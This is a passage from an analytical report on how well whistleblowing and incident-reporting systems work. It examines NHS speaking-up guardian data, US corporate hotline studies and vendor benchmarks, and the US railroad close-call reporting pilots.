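The quarterly figures vary even more. The rate was 3.9% in the first three months of 2024, 2.2% a year later and 3.3% by the end of 2025. New recording guidance took effect in April 2024, and the office had just reminded guardians that fear of detriment does not count. It also stopped letting them correct or add to earlier quarters. Either change could have lowered the count. The lowest quarter began in January 2025, the month the office published advice on preventing detriment, but the advice is unlikely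 to have worked so quickly and then worn off by the autumn.

The minister's reading has some support. If the extra cases had led to widespread open retaliation, guardians would probably have heard about some of it, but they heard about less. This is weak evidence that things did not get sharply worse, and it does not show that reporters are safe. The National Guardian, Jayne Chidgey-Clark, said in the same annual report that some people may not report detriment, and that some guardians had themselves suffered for speaking up in their roles.

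Of the 87 guardians whom Jones and colleagues interviewed, 59 (68%) said that workers suffer detriment for speaking up, while detriment was recorded in roughly 5% of cases. These figures are compatible, although the researchers saw a notable discrepancy between them. In 2018/19 about 500 guardians handled 12,244 cases, or about 24 each. If 4.6% of cases involved detriment and those cases were spread at random among guardians, about 68% of guardians would have seen at least one.

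The interviews are more useful for their accounts of individual cases. After a ward manager raised serious safety concerns about a lack of consultant cover, senior managers moved the ward manager to another job. The guardian and a trade union intervened, and the trust offered an apology and the old job back, but some of the ward's staff had already left. In another trust, someone found a worker's emails to the guardian on an open computer, printed them and gave them to the colleague she had complained about. A third worker lost some flexibility over time off as a punishment, and the guardian got the decision reversed by talking to the manager.

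The national total counts each case once, whether the guardian puts a wrong right within days or the worker resigns. The published series therefore omits the guardians' best evidence that they protect people.

Some recorded detriment may not be retaliation. One worker believed that a manager had cancelled a holiday as a punishment. The guardian looked into it and concluded that the worker had asked too late and the ward needed staff. Such a case still counts as detriment because the national rules go by the worker's perception. This is sensible for encouraging people to come forward, but the figure can then include harm that did not result from speaking up, as well as omit harm that did.

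Guardians would get a better measure by following up everyone who gave their name, as researchers elsewhere have done with people who reported. Many would need more hours to do this.

### The people who do not give feedback

Once a case is closed, guardians ask the worker whether they would speak up again. In 2025/26, guardians received 10,387 answers, equal to 27.5% of that year's cases. This is only an approximate response rate, because some of the answers will be about cases from the year before.

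Of those who answered, 7,880 said they would speak up again, which gives the published 75.9%. There were 27,383 more cases than answers. The true figure would be 93.4% if everyone behind those cases would also have said yes, and 20.9% if none of them would. Both extremes are implausible, but the range cannot be narrowed from the answers alone. If 60% of those who did not answer would speak up again, the overall figure would be 64%, and it would drop below half only if fewer than about 40% of them would.

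People who don't give feedback may be less satisfied than those who do, for several reasons. People who have left the trust are harder to reach, and some will have left because of how it treated them. Workers who never gave a name may be impossible to ask. The guardian usually asks for the feedback, and it is awkward to tell someone who tried to help that you regret going to them. However, satisfied people may also not bother with a form. One guardian in Jones and colleagues' study had heard back from 33 of 89 people and had no way of knowing what the other 56 thought.

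The trend is somewhat easier to interpret than the level. In 2019/20, when 85.3% said yes, the number of answers was also equivalent to 27.5% of cases, so a lower response rate cannot explain the fall, though different kinds of people may now be answering.

The share answering no barely changed, from 2.6% to 2.8%, while "I don't know" rose from 6.5% to 14.3%. Much of that rise happened around the time the new records system arrived, with "I don't know" going from 7% of answers in the last quarter of 2024 to more than 15% in the second quarter of 2025. Guardians may have been entering missing answers differently. The share answering yes recovered to 80% in the first quarter of 2026. But it had already fallen by more than five percentage points between 2021/22 and 2023/24, before the new system, so part of the decline is probably real.

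The National Guardian's Office gave a figure of 74.1% for April to September 2025 in its final annual report and said this demonstrated "sustained confidence" in the process. The figure for the same six months of 2024 was 81.2%.

Even a reliable answer to this question would leave out a lot. A worker may be willing to come back because the guardian was kind and listened, even if the trust did nothing about the concern.

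### What the rest of the staff think

The NHS Staff Survey includes staff who have never met a guardian. Four of its questions produce a score out of 10 for raising concerns. Two cover whether staff feel safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice and whether they trust the organisation to address them. The other two cover the same points for concerns in general. According to the National Guardian's Office, the score fell from 6.45 in 2024 to 6.37 in 2025, its lowest in five years.

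The drop is small, but the survey is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. The score for registered nurses and midwives, a group of more than 200,000, fell by 0.11. Results on all four questions were worse than the year before, and three fell by more than a percentage point.

In 2025, 71.1% of staff felt safe to raise concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% trusted their organisation to act on them. So at least 15.6% of staff felt safe to speak up but did not trust their organisation to act. Protection from detriment would give these people little reason to come forward, because they expect speaking up to be pointless. Fewer than half (47.6%) thought their organisation would act on concerns of any kind.

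One guardian told Jones and colleagues that being ignored was itself a form of detriment. Nobody had reported a reprisal to this guardian, but people came stressed and about to resign because they had already spoken up and nothing had happened. An intermediary could put more people in that position if it receives more concerns than the organisation is prepared to act on.

From 2021/22 to 2025/26, guardians' cases rose by 85% while staff confidence fell to a five-year low. In earlier years, confidence had risen while cases were also rising fast. Jones and colleagues report that an index of four somewhat different survey questions rose from 75.5% in 2015 to 78.7% in 2019. Because cases rose both when confidence was improving and when it was declining, the number of cases is a poor guide to the culture of the health service.

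The recent combination could mean that staff were taking concerns to guardians instead of their managers, or that worse working conditions had given them more to complain about. The four survey questions cannot distinguish between these explanations because they cover only what staff expect to happen.

Comparing trusts by their survey scores also requires care. Jones and colleagues note that trusts with higher scores on the older index were more likely to be rated good or outstanding by CQC. CQC received the index and inspected speaking-up arrangements as part of its assessment of leadership, so the link may be partly circular.

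### The closure of the National Guardian's Office

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review of patient safety bodies, led by Dr Penny Dash, recommended moving the office's work elsewhere. According to Patient Safety Learning, the review aimed to coordinate and rationalise the many roles and responsibilities in patient safety. NHS England says that health care providers were to take over the office's responsibilities, and that the remaining national work would sit alongside its other work on staff voice. These reasons concern who should do the office's work. Guardians themselves remain, and the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires them.

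The office closed on 30 June 2026, three months later than first planned. Its public register of guardians closed too, and its reviews of particular groups of workers stopped. CQC now checks guardian arrangements when it inspects how well a trust is led.

Some people expect staff to be more reluctant to speak up as a result. Health Service Journal (2026) reported experts' warnings of a "chilling effect". In NHS England's consultation, some respondents worried that guardians would hesitate to ask a regulator for advice about a difficult case. NHS England says it will keep its confidential support for guardians suitably separate from its work as an official recipient of whistleblowers' disclosures. If the critics are right, recorded cases could fall, but the effect would be hard to recognise because the data collection changed at the same time.

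NHS England now collects the figures, and since 14 July 2026 trusts and integrated care boards, which plan local services, have been required to submit them. The collection does not cover most other organisations in its first year. In 2025/26 organisations other than trusts logged 4,161 cases, 11% of the total, so any national figure for 2026/27 will need adjusting before it can be compared with earlier figures.

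The guide that NHS England published on 23 July 2026 asks for the number of cases in each of six groups:

- cases that someone raised anonymously
- cases with an element of patient safety or quality of care
- cases with an element of worker safety or wellbeing
- cases with an element of bullying or harassment
- cases with an element of other inappropriate attitudes or behaviours
- cases in which the worker describes disadvantageous or demeaning treatment for speaking up

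The definitions are close to the old ones, and most rely on the worker's own perception. The portal accepts only numbers. The guide defines no count of people who would speak up again, so the only national measure that came from workers after their cases closed may disappear. The guide also has no definition for profession or ethnicity. Jones and colleagues had found that most guardians did not collect data on ethnicity, often because the national return did not require it. They criticised the omission because staff from ethnic minorities face additional barriers to speaking up. Without such data, nobody can tell from the national figures whether these staff use guardians less or suffer detriment more.

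The public may not see the new figures, which would leave the nine-year series without a public successor. According to the guide, NHS England will not publish the data centrally, and the owners of the collection will decide where to publish it. NHS England has said that wider access will be through the Model Health System, an online tool for comparing NHS organisations.

Guardians used to send their counts to the National Guardian's Office, which could not penalise a trust for them. Trusts now submit the counts themselves, through up to three people they nominate, and NHS England says the data will inform its framework for overseeing trusts. A trust whose guardian has recorded a lot of detriment therefore has more reason than before to question whether each case counts as detriment. The guide leaves the checking of submissions to "appropriate local governance".

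## US company hotlines, lawsuits and test calls

The English guardian figures don't cover what happens after a case closes, but lawsuits and government fines against US listed companies provide a record of wrongdoing from outside the reporting channel. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires these companies to have a channel for employees' anonymous complaints about accounting.

### Two million hotline reports

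Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. NAVEX, which supplied the companies' hotline systems, provided the data but withheld names and everything reporters had written in their own words. The researchers could see each report's subject, how much information it contained, how often managers opened it and what the company concluded. Human resources matters such as discrimination and harassment made up 54.9% of the reports, workplace safety 8.1%, and accounting, the subject for which Congress required the hotlines, 0.7%.

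Stubben and Welch judged how actively a company used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers reviewed them. Managers opened the average report six times, according to Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag*, an interview with Welch. They looked more often at reports about accounting, retaliation or management involvement, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*.

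The researchers then compared the number of reports at each company with its later government fines and material lawsuits, meaning those big enough to matter to investors. The data on fines came from a database kept by the nonprofit Good Jobs First. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer fines and lawsuits, and the amounts involved were lower. This fits the idea that reports help managers deal with problems early, because if reports simply tracked problems, companies with more of them should face more fines and lawsuits.

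The size of the association is less certain than its direction. The usual percentages come from *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a 2018 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog in which Stubben and Welch summarised a draft covering just over 900 companies. They measured use in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely companies differ from the average. One standard deviation more use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlements in the next year. Over three years, it was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements.

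Those are draft figures, and they changed between versions. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives 3.8% and 9.1% for the first year. The abstract published in 2020 gives no percentages, and neither it nor the 2018 summary gives the size of the difference in fines. The final estimates are in the tables of the published paper. If the draft figures are about right, a company that would otherwise have 100 pending lawsuits would have about 96 a year later, which is a modest difference.

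### Why busier hotlines might go with fewer lawsuits

As with Edmondson's hospital units, differences in how readily people report seem to outweigh differences in the number of problems. If hotline counts mainly measured how much was going wrong, companies with more reports would also have more lawsuits, but they had fewer. More of their employees would probably also go to regulators, but the 2018 draft found no sign of this.

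Willingness to report can also change quickly. Sexual harassment claims rose sharply in 2017 as the #MeToo movement grew. In *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, Welch and Stubben (2020) ask whether harassment had suddenly become more common or people had become more willing to speak about harassment that had gone on for years.

However, none of this shows that hotline reports prevent lawsuits. A company with a careful board may advertise its hotline and also break fewer laws. It would then have more reports and fewer lawsuits even if its managers never acted on a report. The study's own findings make this a serious possibility. A draft quoted in Pelletier's *Whistleblower Hotlines* (2019) found that companies with weaker governance and internal controls used their hotlines less, as did fast-growing companies and those with signs of manipulated earnings. In their 2018 summary,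 Stubben and Welch suggested that companies that manipulate earnings may choose not to promote a hotline, or that a busy hotline may prevent the manipulation. Both explanations also apply to lawsuits.

According to Welch, the analysis allowed for company size and industry. It also compared reports with later outcomes, which makes it less likely that the lawsuits caused the reports. Neither precaution accounts for good management, which could influence both the reports and the outcomes. A randomised trial would account for it, as it would for hospital error reports.

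The law could also produce part of the association. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, explains that US sentencing rules can cut a convicted company's fine by up to 95% if it had an effective compliance programme, including an anonymous hotline, at the time of the offence. A company facing some kinds of harassment claim can also use a well-advertised hotline as evidence that it took reasonable care. All the companies in Stubben and Welch's data had a hotline, but a company with a busy one can argue more convincingly that its programme works, so it might pay less for the same misconduct.

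Lawsuits and fines also measure legal exposure rather than hazard. A chemical plant can run for years with a faulty relief valve and never be sued, while a company whose employees are in no physical danger can pay a large settlement over discrimination. Most hotline reports concern human resources, so the most likely benefit is that managers settle grievances before they reach a lawyer. That may be good for the employee and the company, but it is little evidence that dangerous processes get fixed.

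Sometimes a lawsuit does reveal harm to a reporter. Audit Analytics describes two employees of MiMedx, a US company, who reported improper accounting to corporate officials in 2016. The company denied the allegations and sued them, and they sued the company over retaliation. An internal investigation later found misconduct. When a company treats reporters this way, their reports may lead to more lawsuits.

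NAVEX's role is another reason for some caution, because it sells hotlines. All the companies studied were its customers, so the study cannot compare companies that have a hotline with companies that have none. That does not make the data wrong, and the fines came from an independent source. But NAVEX's marketing claims much more than the study shows. Its *Whistleblowing & Corporate Reputation* advertises that more internal reporting can lower fines by as much as $8 million, although the study found only an association. Boise State University's *The Whistleblowing Paradox* (2026) likewise cites Stubben and Welch as evidence that well-designed systems can significantly reduce misconduct.

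In their article for managers, Welch and Stubben summarize the lesson as "More issues reported is a good thing." This is reasonable advice against suppressing reports, which Welch points out a company can easily do by changing the hotline's phone number and telling nobody. It is less useful to a board whose number of reports has just doubled, because the board cannot tell from an average across 1,000 companies why its own reports rose.

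### What the vendor's benchmarks measure

Companies usually judge their report counts against vendor benchmarks. In NAVEX's 2025 data, the latest available, the median organisation received a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees, up from 1.57 the year before. The middle 80% of organisations ranged from 0.3 to 13.6, so one company can receive more than 40 times as many reports per employee as another without either being an outlier.

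Some of that spread comes from differences in record-keeping. Organisations that log only web and phone reports had a median of 1.06, compared with 2.36 for those that also log emails, letters and conversations.

NAVEX also leaves out every organisation with fewer than ten reports in the year, so a company with 400 employees needs at least 2.5 reports per 100 employees to appear. This probably helps explain why the median is 3.27 reports per 100 employees for organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees but close to 1 for larger ones. The cutoff also excludes companies that received no reports, which made up 22% of ASIC's Australian sample.

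The median anonymity rate across organisations in NAVEX's data was 55%, close to the 56% of cases that Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, counts as anonymous. The share of all reports that are anonymous is much lower. Weighting NAVEX's anonymity rate for each type of report by how common that type is gives about 28%, roughly half the median. That agrees with Welch and Stubben's finding that 71.5% of reporters gave their identity. The overall rate is lower than the median because large organisations contribute many more reports and tend to have lower anonymity rates.

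The median substantiation rate was 44%, but it varied widely with the type of allegation. The table shows some of NAVEX's figures for all reports in 2025.

| Type of report | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 0.4% | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy and protection | 5.3% | 8% | 74% |
| Health and safety | 6.6% | 30% | 64% |
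| Workplace civility | 7.9% | 43% | 48% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 2.3% | 29% | 46% |
| Harassment | 4.6% | 41% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 5.6% | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 1.2% | 31% | 16% |

NAVEX considers a high substantiation rate generally a good sign, because it suggests well-informed reporters and competent investigators. But the rate can fall when a workplace becomes safer. Suppose a company investigates 50 health and safety allegations and 50 discrimination allegations, and substantiates them at the rates in the table. Its overall rate is 48%. If safety then improves and the safety allegations halve, the overall rate drops to about 43%, although the investigators are just as good as before.

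Making a channel more welcoming can have a similar effect. In *Value of Compliance Data*, Welch (2021) found that companies that call their system a "help line" receive more reports but substantiate a smaller share of them, perhaps because people then bring concerns they are less sure of. The opposite can happen in a frightened workforce, where only people with solid proof come forward and the company substantiates most reports. Companies were also 48% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. Welch suggests this may be because people don't pass on what they have only heard about unless it is serious, or because direct witnesses are too afraid to report.

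The substantiation rate also depends on how investigators close cases, because NAVEX excludes those closed for "insufficient information". If a company substantiates 30 cases, rejects 40 and closes 30 for insufficient information, its rate is 30 out of 70, or 43%. If it moves 20 of the rejected cases into the third group, the rate rises to 60%, although the number of substantiated cases is still 30.

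Anonymous reports are less likely to be substantiated than named ones (34% against 50%), but this doesn't necessarily mean they are less truthful. In the median organisation, only 31% of people who report anonymously return to the system, so investigators often cannot ask them questions.

The thoroughness of an investigation may also affect whether a report is substantiated. In ASIC's data, companies that took less than three weeks on average to investigate substantiated 15% of qualifying disclosures, while groups of slower companies averaged between 26% and 33%. But only four companies were that fast, and they may have received weaker allegations. Someone outside the company would have to reinvestigate a sample of closed cases to find out whether its conclusions were right.

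These weaknesses matter most for retaliation. NAVEX's customers logged about 28,000 allegations of it in 2025, or 1.2% of 2.37 million reports. Corporate Board Member takes the small share of such reports in the earlier data as a sign that retaliation is rare, but NAVEX warns that few retaliation reports do not necessarily mean a low risk. The 16% substantiation rate also does not show that the other 84% of allegations were false. The investigator has to establish why a manager denied someone a promotion, for example, and the manager will usually have another explanation. The company is also judging whether it broke its own promise to protect the reporter.

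### Soltes's test of company hotlines

These figures cover only reports that got through. If a hotline doesn't work, the company receives no reports and may conclude that nothing is wrong. In 2017, 21st Century Fox faced claims that it had ignored the conduct of one of its television hosts. It responded that no employee had ever complained through its anonymous hotline. According to people familiar with the company, nobody there had talked about having one. Fox said the hotline had existed for more than a decade, but that the company had only recently begun to highlight it.

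Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who recounts that case, tested company hotlines himself. He picked 250 companies at random from 685 large and mid-sized US listed firms and looked for the reporting channels they advertised, usually in their codes of conduct. He called each phone line and said he wanted to make an anonymous report. Once the person who answered confirmed that he could, he said he would call back later and hung up. He also followed the links to each web channel.

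Of the 231 companies whose channels Soltes could test, 49 (21%) had at least one obstacle. Those 49 are 20% of the full sample, which includes 19 companies that kept their hotline details behind a login or were otherwise impossible to test. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes 2020), the published version, also reports one-fifth.

Phone lines were fairly reliable, with five obstacles among 214 lines. Web channels accounted for 43 of the 53 obstacles. In 20 cases, the link led to the hotline provider's general page, and an employee who called the number there would have to ask the employer for the right web address. Another 13 sites were incomplete or did not work. Four email addresses bounced. One company's email channel was described as anonymous but accepted messages only from company accounts. At another company, the woman who answered the phone told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used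 caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report.

The invented concerns were a separate part of the study. Soltes sent them by web form or email, because phone operators in his pilot had written down the same story in very different ways. There were four:

- a city council member wants to use the company's car park for his child's school, and could influence a future planning decision
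- staff have been told to hold back invoices
- an employee has seen a photograph of a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally and is afraid to work with him
- a worker who does not drink for religious reasons sees an important client go to colleagues who do

Each message asked the company what to do. A company may investigate an ordinary allegation without telling the reporter anything, but it would be expected to answer a question. Soltes sent the messages in random order over two months and checked for replies after about two weeks, ignoring automatic acknowledgements.

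Companies closed or failed to answer 64 of 638 inquiries (10%) in that time. The average reply took 4.7 days. Results were similar for inquiries about finance and those about staff. Soltes concluded that the common complaint that companies ignore their hotlines was overstated.

Soltes knew how many concerns he had sent, so he could calculate what share got an answer. A company cannot calculate this from its own count because its records leave out employees who found a dead link and gave up. Soltes could also compare how different companies handled the same concern. Of the 46 that gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more details, about half said yes and half said no. Some companies treated the delayed invoices as possible fraud, others treated them as ordinary cash management, and two referred the question to human resources.

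Large companies are more likely to have dedicated compliance staff, so the test probably makes hotlines in general look better than they are. But some employees may have had a correct link on an internal site that Soltes could not see. Web reporting had the most obstacles in his test, and it matters more now than during his fieldwork in 2017, because it has since overtaken phone reporting among NAVEX's customers (34% against 25% of reports in 2025). Hiring a big vendor did not guarantee a working web channel, since two providers, NAVEX and Convercent, ran 140 of the 154 he catalogued.

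A prompt reply also does not show that a company will investigate a concern properly. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year that nobody adequately investigated before 2014. At least seven calls over two years concerned one scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000. The manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. ADT would have received credit on Soltes's test for answering those calls. The test also could not measure retaliation, because no real employee had reported anything.

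More realistic tests would follow a concern further, but companies would have to spend money investigating something that never happened. Compliance Week's *When academic studies and hoax hotline claims go ‘off the rails’* describes a doctoral student in Singapore who sent companies fabricated allegations, including one that accused a senior executive of insider trading. Companies paid for follow-up work, in some cases by outside lawyers, before learning the claims were part of a research project. Soltes had tried to avoid this by asking about conduct that might happen and giving too little detail for a costly investigation. He suggested that law enforcement agencies make similar checks before giving a company credit for its hotline.

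## Confidential close-call reporting on US railroads

Soltes could check whether company hotlines answered people, but not whether any workplace became safer. Safety improvements are easier to check on railroads, because derailments are hard to hide and US railroads must record them whether or not anyone gave a warning. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, used those records to evaluate its Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which collects workers' reports of near misses and unsafe conditions.

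*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2002, accidents caused by human error had shown no major improvement for a decade. The Federal Railroad Administration's accident database recorded what had happened but not why, and workers had good reason not to explain, because railroads punished people who broke safety rules. A 1908 law also required injured workers to prove that the railroad was negligent to get compensation, so each side gained by blaming the other.

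### What happens to a report

Suppose a crew takes a train through a switch set for the other track and damages it. A crew member sends a report to an agency outside the railroad. NASA now handles these reports, although the Bureau of Transportation Statistics did so for the first three pilot sites. As with NASA's aviation reports, analysts merge duplicates, interview the reporter if they can, and remove identifying details.

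The record then goes to a peer review team at the railroad, made up of union representatives, managers and FRA inspectors. The team traces the event back through its causes until it finds something to fix. It can make some fixes itself, and senior managers decide on the rest. One pilot site added reflective markers so that crews could see which way a switch was set. Another moved a dumpster because the truck that emptied it was getting too close to the track. The railroad is also supposed to check whether its fixes worked and tell the workforce about them.

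*Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that NASA took 30 to 90 days to process a report, including a 30-day hold meant to make it harder for managers to work out who had written it. NASA can warn a railroad about an urgent hazard within about five days. When analysts phone reporters for more detail, they reach only 50–60% of them.

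Workers also get some protection from discipline. Locomotive engineers normally lose their certification if they break certain operating rules, and the FRA can fine a railroad that fails to act. The FRA waives these requirements for events the programme covers. Each railroad negotiates the list of covered events with its unions and the FRA.

If the railroad needs to know immediately about an event such as a damaged switch, the worker must also tell a manager promptly to get the protection. The worker then has immunity but no confidentiality. This protection does not cover events that cause an injury or are serious enough to require a report from the railroad to the FRA. One pilot site excluded even minor derailments.

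Workers can misjudge what the programme covers. Multer and colleagues describe employees who reported an event believing they were protected, then faced discipline because the peer review team decided they were not. At one pilot site, a worker lost six months of work over an offence related to his report. Confidentiality is also limited at very small railroads, where managers can often identify a reporter from the time of day or the type of job. The pilots do seem to have kept names secret. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Update from C3RS Lessons Learned Team* (2014) recorded no leaks after thousands of reports.

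Railroads got new information from the reports. At the three sites with data, 910 of 1,630 reports (56%) described events that the reporter had not also told the railroad about.

### Derailments before and after

Four railroads volunteered for five-year pilots. The organisers tried to recruit three others, which did not join. The pilots covered about 2,500 Union Pacific workers around North Platte, Nebraska, from 2007, 350 Canadian Pacific workers around Chicago from 2008, 1,700 workers at New Jersey Transit from 2009 and 1,400 at Amtrak from 2011. The evaluation ended in 2017. Ranney and colleagues do not name the railroads in their results, and call them Sites 1 to 4. Sites 1 and 4 were freight railroads, and Sites 2 and 3 were passenger railroads.

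Ranney and colleagues compared each site's records from before the programme with those from later years. Derailments can fall for many reasons, such as better track or less traffic, so they also looked for similar places without the programme. If derailments fall at the pilot site but not at the comparison site, the programme is a more likely cause, assuming the two places would otherwise have changed in the same way. Only Sites 1 and 4 had comparison data.

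| Site and measure | Before | After | Change | Change at comparison site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1: human-error derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9% (not significant) |
| Site 2: derailments from damaged switches per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No data |
| Site 2: injuries per month | 9.29 | 7.60 | −18% | No data |
| Site 3: yard derailments per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% (not significant) | No data |
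| Site 4: human-error derailments per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41% (not significant) | −39% |
| Site 4: all derailments per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | −40% |

The "before" period for Site 2 includes months during the pilot when workers or the peer review team made little use of the programme. For Site 1, it includes the first six months, before any fixes.

Human-error derailments fell by 41% at both Site 1 and Site 4, but the comparison data lead to opposite conclusions. The rate barely changed at Site 1's comparison site. If Site 1 had followed the same trend, its rate would have risen to about 5.3, so the actual rate of 2.87 was 46% lower than expected. At Site 4, derailments fell almost as much in the areas without the programme, so Ranney and colleagues concluded that it had no effect there. Without the comparison, the Site 4 result might have seemed promising but too small to reach significance.

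Some Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) summaries instead give the number of cars moved between incidents. At Site 1, this rose from about 20,600 cars per human-error derailment to about 34,800. An earlier FRA midterm result was a 31% increase in cars moved between incidents at one unnamed site, equivalent to 24% fewer incidents per car.

The falls at Sites 2 and 3 are harder to interpret because nobody knows what would have happened there without the programme. Both were smaller than the 39% fall in the areas of Site 4's railroad that had no programme, so a general improvement at those sites' railroads could account for both falls entirely.

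The evidence from Site 2 is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, though, because use of the programme there rose and fell. Derailments from damaged switches returned to roughly their old rate in the seven months when nobody reported a damaged switch. Injuries rose again for more than a year when many members of the peer review team left at once and work on fixes slowed. A general improvement in safety would not usually reverse at those times.

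The drop in switch derailments also has a plausible explanation. Crews at Site 2 said that people used to repair damaged switches themselves to avoid punishment, and when a repair was bad, the next train would derail. With protection from discipline, they could tell a manager, who sent someone qualified. Site 2 also had unusually heavy snow during the programme, which can cause derailments. After adjusting for snowfall, Ranney and colleagues estimated that the reduction would have been close to 50%.

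### Other explanations for the results

Site 1 has the strongest result, but close-call reporting may not account for all of it. Ranney and colleagues mention that another large safety programme began around the time that reporting at Site 1 slowed, in the second year of the pilot. They had rejected one possible comparison site because it had a competing safety initiative. If the other programme covered Site 1 but not the comparison site, the derailment records are not enough to separate its effect from that of close-call reporting.

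Site 1 also began with more than twice the comparison site's derailment rate, and its rate was still higher at the end. A site with a bad record has more easy problems to fix, and managers may pay it more attention with or without a reporting system. A single comparison site, which the railroad suggested, is not enough to rule out these explanations.

The choice of measures is another weakness. Ranney and colleagues chose different outcomes for different sites after asking staff and managers what the fixes could have improved. They could also split the data at a date when interviewees said safety had begun to improve. Choosing measures and dates this way makes a good result more likely to appear by chance, although it makes sense to look for fewer switch derailments at a site that worked on switches.

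Good relations between managers and unions could also explain why some pilots did better than others. At Sites 1, 2 and 3, union members helped put fixes in place, and managers settled disciplinary disputes in ways that kept workers' trust. Neither happened at Site 4. This cooperation might have reduced derailments even without the reporting system, just as a good nurse manager might improve both error reporting and care.

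Changes in record-keeping are a less likely explanation. Protection from discipline should make crews more willing to admit to minor incidents, which would raise the recorded number. That seems to have happened with damaged switches at Site 1, where incidents in the category that mostly covers them rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month. Meanwhile, the cost of human-error incidents per car moved fell by 53%, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the calculation left out one month with a derailment that did more than $2 million of damage.

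### Discipline, trust and the number of reports

At Site 3, disciplinary hearings for breaking operating rules fell by 39%, from 3.3 to 2.0 a month. Ranney and colleagues estimate that the railroad avoided 89 hearings and saved about $890,000. They write in their summary that hearings fell at two sites, but only Site 3 supplied data.

Fewer hearings mean that fewer workers faced formal punishment, which benefits them, but the drop does not show that workers broke fewer rules, because the programme itself prevents some hearings. Ranney and colleagues recognised a similar problem with speeding, the most common subject of reports. They could not measure safety by the number of engineers who lost their certification, because filing a report could prevent the loss. Counting hearings also misses informal harm to reporters, such as a supervisor giving them worse shifts.

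Surveys at the start and end of the pilots found workers' opinions of their supervisors improved at all four sites. On a five-point scale, ratings of supervisors' fairness rose from 2.4 to 2.8 at Site 1, from 2.6 to 2.8 at Site 2 and from 2.7 to 3.2 at Site 4. Site 3 used its own survey, so its scores are not directly comparable. Other results were mixed. Workers' ratings of how much the organisation cared about them did not rise significantly at Sites 1, 2 and 4, and workers at Site 4 thought their colleagues had become less helpful.

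Site 4 had the largest rise in supervisors' fairness but no detectable effect on derailments, so better relations with supervisors are not enough to show that the work has become safer. The published results also include no survey of similar workplaces outside the programme, where opinions may have been improving too.

Site 4 also had the most reports, with 3.1 a month per 100 eligible workers. Site 1's rate fell from 1.37 to 0.87, and the other two sites averaged at most 0.8 in either part of the study period. Many reports from Site 4 had too little detail for the peer review team to find a cause. Ranney and colleagues think some workers there cared more about immunity than about preventing a repeat.

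The number of reports did not follow workers' stated willingness to report either. At Site 1, the share willing to report rose from about half to 83%, but reports per worker fell by 37%. At Site 4, which would have ranked best by report volume, the share willing to report fell from 82% to 62% while the reporting rate stayed roughly constant. Among the unwilling workers at Site 4, 55% said reporting was too much bother, 29% feared punishment and 23% thought nothing would change.

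### The programme since the pilots

Both freight railroads left after their pilots. Site 1 considered its pilot a success but worried about confidentiality and the FRA's plan to share anonymised reports across the industry. Site 4 could not agree on new terms with its unions and the FRA. When Ranney and colleagues finished their report, eight railroads were taking part, and all of them ran passenger services.

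The programme has since grown, mainly among small railroads. Multer and colleagues say that 13 more railroads joined during the recovery from the pandemic, although some participants withdrew during the study. Reports fell by 64% from 2019 to 2020 and, by May 2024, had not returned to their 2018 peak, although more railroads were taking part. Much of the longer-term rise in reporting, which Multer and colleagues treat as a sign of success, came as new railroads joined.

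In an FRA comparison of accident rates per million train miles, participating railroads had lower rates than other railroads in some cases, but not consistently over time. The comparison could not account for other differences between the two groups, so it neither confirms nor refutes the results from the pilots. A more informative study would track each railroad's accident rate before and after it joined and compare it with the rates at railroads that had not yet joined.

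Most of the known fixes are modest. Multer and colleagues classified 232 of them and found that 43.5% were administrative, such as new procedures or training. Another 27.2% conveyed information through means such as signs and notices, which can prevent accidents only if people read and remember them. Only 15.5% changed equipment or the design of the work.

Of the railroads Multer and colleagues studied, only Metro-North, a commuter railroad near New York, formally tracked its fixes and analysed its safety data. It hired a manager to run the programme and built a dashboard where any employee can see what people are reporting. *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also called for better sharing of the programme's lessons.

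A large railroad recently tried the system again. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes staff distrust and the pilot's short duration as difficulties. The evaluation used interviews with safety managers and peer review team members to help improve the pilot, so it does not show whether accidents fell.

### NASA's aviation system and the frequency of events

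The railroad programme is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, pilots must report an incident within 10 days to get the system's protection from penalties. The FAA's *Business Rules* bar the regulator from using these reports to punish anyone, except for accidents or crimes. NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* explains that such systems usually have to exclude intentional unsafe acts as well.

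A railroad report goes to a team at the reporter's own company, which can act on the problem but may also guess who sent the report. NASA's aviation staff cannot fix a hazard themselves, but they can more easily notice one that affects many airlines.

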